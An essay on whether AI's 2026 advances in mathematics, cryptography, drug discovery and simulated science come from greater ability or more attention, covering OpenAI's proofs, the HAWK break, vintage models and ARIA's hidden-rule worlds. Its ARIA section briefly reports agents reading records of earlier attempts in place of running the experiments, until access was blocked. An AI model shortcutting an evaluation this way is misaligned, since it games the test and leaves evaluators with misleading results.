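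Mathematicians had already tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on it in 2010 and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about overlapping sets. Neither succeeded. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch disproof took or how much people guided it.

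### Breaking a signature scheme

In cryptography, too, an idea can be enough to solve a problem. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents so that nobody could forge the signature, even with a quantum computer. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

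Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting strength from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The result took effect that quickly because nobody was using HAWK yet. If banks and phone makers had already built it into their products, replacing it could have taken years, however quickly the AI found the flaw. Machine thinking is also not always cheap, since the $100,000 spent here would pay many researchers for a year.

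### Did mathematicians lack ability or attention?

Able people had worked on the matrix exponent and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for years, so AI's success with them is evidence that greater ability helped more than additional attention. These are only two problems, but a much larger set of results supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, reports results on 372 problems, all from one internal model.

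Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, about 63 per cent are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A large number of searchers is therefore unlikely to explain the success.

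AI appears to have done better on prominent problems than on obscure ones, which suggests that neglect was not the main obstacle. The results include 90 of the 500 problems ranked highest in a list compiled with AI. The model therefore had results for at least 18 per cent of the prominent problems it tried, and for at most about 8 per cent of the others. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have been keener to publish results on famous problems.

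OpenAI released nothing on more than nine-tenths of the 4,000 problems, although they needed no laboratory and the model could work on them for hours. Cheap thinking of this quality was therefore not enough to solve most of them. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, which is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had left unsolved for decades.

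Checking was also easy, which made it worthwhile to try so many. Few inventors can test their ideas as easily. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three papers that had no Lean version, after somebody found a wrong sign. An error like that can go unnoticed for a long time in a written argument, but Lean would reject it immediately.

Mathematicians may also have been held back by what they believed the answer to be. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. OpenAI explains that a rescaled grid does slightly better, and that mathematicians widely believed nothing could do much better. In 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI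 announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, finding them took only a straightforward query to a chatbot. If most mathematicians were trying to prove that the grid was best, they resembled the inventors who kept improving pedal carriages. But it isn't clear how many looked seriously for a better arrangement.

Many of the October proofs applied old results in new settings. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 problems to see which methods were new, and found this pattern repeatedly. A proof in number theory used a 2009 theorem about computer circuits, and one about a structure called Thompson's group used a 1983 theorem about functions that leave no point in place. Those theorems had been available for 17 and 43 years, but the people who knew them may not have known about the problems the theorems could solve.

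This resembles the maser, which also needed somebody who knew two fields. A model trained on the whole mathematical literature has a large advantage in these cases. The 2026 results show the value of very broad knowledge as well as cleverness, and the two are hard to separate.

### Drugs still have to go through trials

Progress has been much slower on rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine found the drug with AI, and the first patient in its Phase 3 trial received it on 9 September 2026. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

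The company says it took about eighteen months to choose a target in the body and a molecule to act on it, and that it had the molecule by early 2021. Approval in 2029 or 2030 would come about nine years after the AI's main contribution. Making both choices instantly would have shortened the whole project by only about a seventh.

Better thinking could still speed up medicine without shortening any trial. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped companies choose drugs that succeeded twice as often, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. One drug can't show whether this is happening, and rentosertib may fail.

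In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

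A growing backlog is what one would expect if experiments were the limit, but it does not mean that progress has stalled. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight. With AI, it thinks of fifteen and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by five a month instead of two, even though it tests 25 per cent more hypotheses. It can also pick the best ten from a longer list. The number of finished experiments and their success rate would be better evidence of progress than scientists' impressions of their backlog.

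Mathematical problems are also more precise than medical ones. A proof is either right or wrong, while a biologist often has to decide what would count as an answer. If AI is better at precise problems than at vague ones, it would do better in mathematics even if medicine needed no experiments. The best way to separate these explanations would be to look at how well AI does on theoretical work in biology or physics that needs no new data but has no simple test of success.

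### Could AI have discovered relativity?

To test whether AI can have an important idea, some researchers hide the answer from it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Language models trained only on text from before a certain date, called vintage models, already exist.

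The largest one in April 2026 was talkie, with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pre-1931 books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases in English. They also trained a modern twin of the same design on web text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in general knowledge.

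Levine and colleagues then measured how unexpected nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more unexpected, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the measure levelled off. They also tested whether the model could learn to write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, from a few examples. Given a hundred tries at each problem, it solved a few. Each correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the example was a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to produce one that moves them back.

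That is a small success, but the model could not have remembered the answer. Levine and colleagues suggest harder tests of the same kind, such as whether a vintage model can come up with the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

The maser would be another good test, because the two ideas behind it are older than talkie's training cutoff. A model that combined them would have made a connection that Charles Townes didn't make until 1951. Inhaled anaesthesia would be harder to test, because the model's training text would have to end soon after Humphry Davy suggested it in 1800, and much less text survives from before then.

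Leaks of later knowledge are a serious problem for all these tests. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed too recent, but talkie still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A wrongly dated book or a modern introduction to an old one is enough to give away an answer. Information from modern AI can also leak in during later training, because the team used Claude models to rate talkie's replies and hold practice conversations with it.

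Old text is also hard to learn from. Programs that turn scanned pages into text make many mistakes, and models trained on their raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and think enough old text exists to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. A vintage model's failure to invent something is therefore very weak evidence of what today's best models could do.

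Michael Hla trained a vintage model on text written before 1900 and looked for signs of relativity and quantum theory in its answers. The model came close to some of their ideas but did not arrive at either theory. Near-misses are difficult to judge, because a person who already knows the answer can hint at it in the question or read too much into a vague reply. It would help to ask the model for a hundred predictions and count the wrong ones as well.

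### The argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models could not pass Hassabis's test even if given everything Einstein knew. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds a general rule in many examples. Deduction works out what follows from a rule. Abduction, the "jump" in the title, proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that their design makes them incapable of abduction.

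General relativity is his main evidence. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to explain, and there was hardly any. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system designed only to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and it might have added a planet instead of replacing the theory of gravity.

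Deduction could not have supplied the starting point either, because it needs premises. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI could probably have derived the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved time. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistake about weak gravity, which delayed them by two years.

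But Einstein first had to think of the assumptions. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a box that accelerates through empty space. Everything the physicist lets go of seems to fall at the same rate, as it would on Earth, so Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks this depended on imagining a physical sensation, and that a model trained only on text can't do that. He suggests that AI will need simulated worlds in which it can act and observe the consequences.

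The argument shows how Einstein got the idea, but not that this was the only way to get it. Physicists had written for centuries that all bodies fall at the same rate, and anyone could describe in words what happens inside an accelerating box. A model might connect the two descriptions without ever having felt itself fall or accelerate. Zahavy concedes that an AI could have noticed that Newton's theory clashed with the new physics of light, which would have given it a reason to look for a new theory.

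The mathematical results that came after his paper also weaken its argument. He says mathematics needs jumps as well, though of a different kind. A proof consists of deductions, but somebody must first decide what to construct. Xie judged that several of the October proofs contain devices with no known precedent. One of these proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Xie's judgements are provisional, and an AI made the first reading of each proof. But if even a few are right, a language model can do more than rearrange existing methods.

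The stronger half of Zahavy's case still holds. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the largest inventions in modern mathematics, and every proof answered a question somebody had already asked. Neither general relativity nor the flying shuttle was on a list of problems for Einstein or weavers to solve.

### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

A different test hides the answer by using made-up laws of nature. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, according to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The agency keeps the details secret so that they don't end up in future models' training data.

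Its system, Albert, has separate AI agents for different jobs. One explores the world with three to six simulated instruments, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours, until the system submits a theory. Two other AI models count the correct rules, and people checked many of the results.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
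|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

ARIA reports that scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. In ecology, genetics and physics there were still some rules that no model found.

Zahavy could call much of this induction, since the agents could run as many experiments as time allowed, whereas Einstein had to think of general relativity with almost no new data. But the results count against the simpler claim that a language model can only repeat variations of rules from its training text, because at least one model worked out all the rules of a chemistry that no book describes.

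ARIA's scoring was generous. It ran each model three times in each world, kept the best result, and did not subtract points for wrong rules. A model with a 30 per cent chance of finding a certain rule in one attempt would have a 66 per cent chance of finding it at least once in three. A scientist choosing among three conflicting theories would also care how many of the proposed rules were false.

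In early runs, agents sometimes read the records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so ARIA had to block their access. In a real laboratory, reading earlier results would be sensible.

ARIA also tested whether extra tools make the search more efficient. The task was to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with a charge for every experiment. Some versions could write their own programs and others could keep notes on good strategies, but neither tool automatically helped much. Writing programs sometimes helped a model search efficiently, but sometimes led to long rounds of debugging.

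### Cheap ideas that nobody is looking for

There is no clear example yet of AI finding a simple, useful device that people could have built decades earlier. Such an example would be the most relevant evidence about inventions like the flying shuttle. The results in mathematics are poor evidence of whether AI can find such devices, because people chose the problems. OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000, and ARIA told its agents that there were hidden rules to find.

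One reason for the lack of examples may be that few people have tried. An AI company can show what its model can do by solving a famous problem, and a proof checker can confirm the result within hours. A better tool for picking fruit would bring less prestige. Somebody would also have to build it, try it on a farm and find out whether anyone wanted it, because an idea can work and still not sell, as happened at first with the wheeled suitcase.

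It is also possible that there are few such ideas left, as Ridley believes, in which case even an excellent searcher would find little.

A direct test would not be very expensive. Researchers could record ordinary work in laundries, farms, kitchens and hospital wards, and ask AI agents to look for annoyances that the workers have stopped noticing. The agents would propose fixes that use only kinds of parts that have been available for at least thirty years. Researchers could then search for earlier versions, have a workshop build the hundred most promising devices, give them to the workers, and count how many are still in use six months later.

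Experienced engineers should get the same recordings and the same prototype budget as the AI. If they found as many useful devices, the devices would have been missing for lack of attention, which AI could still supply more cheaply. If the AI found many that the engineers missed, ability would have mattered too.
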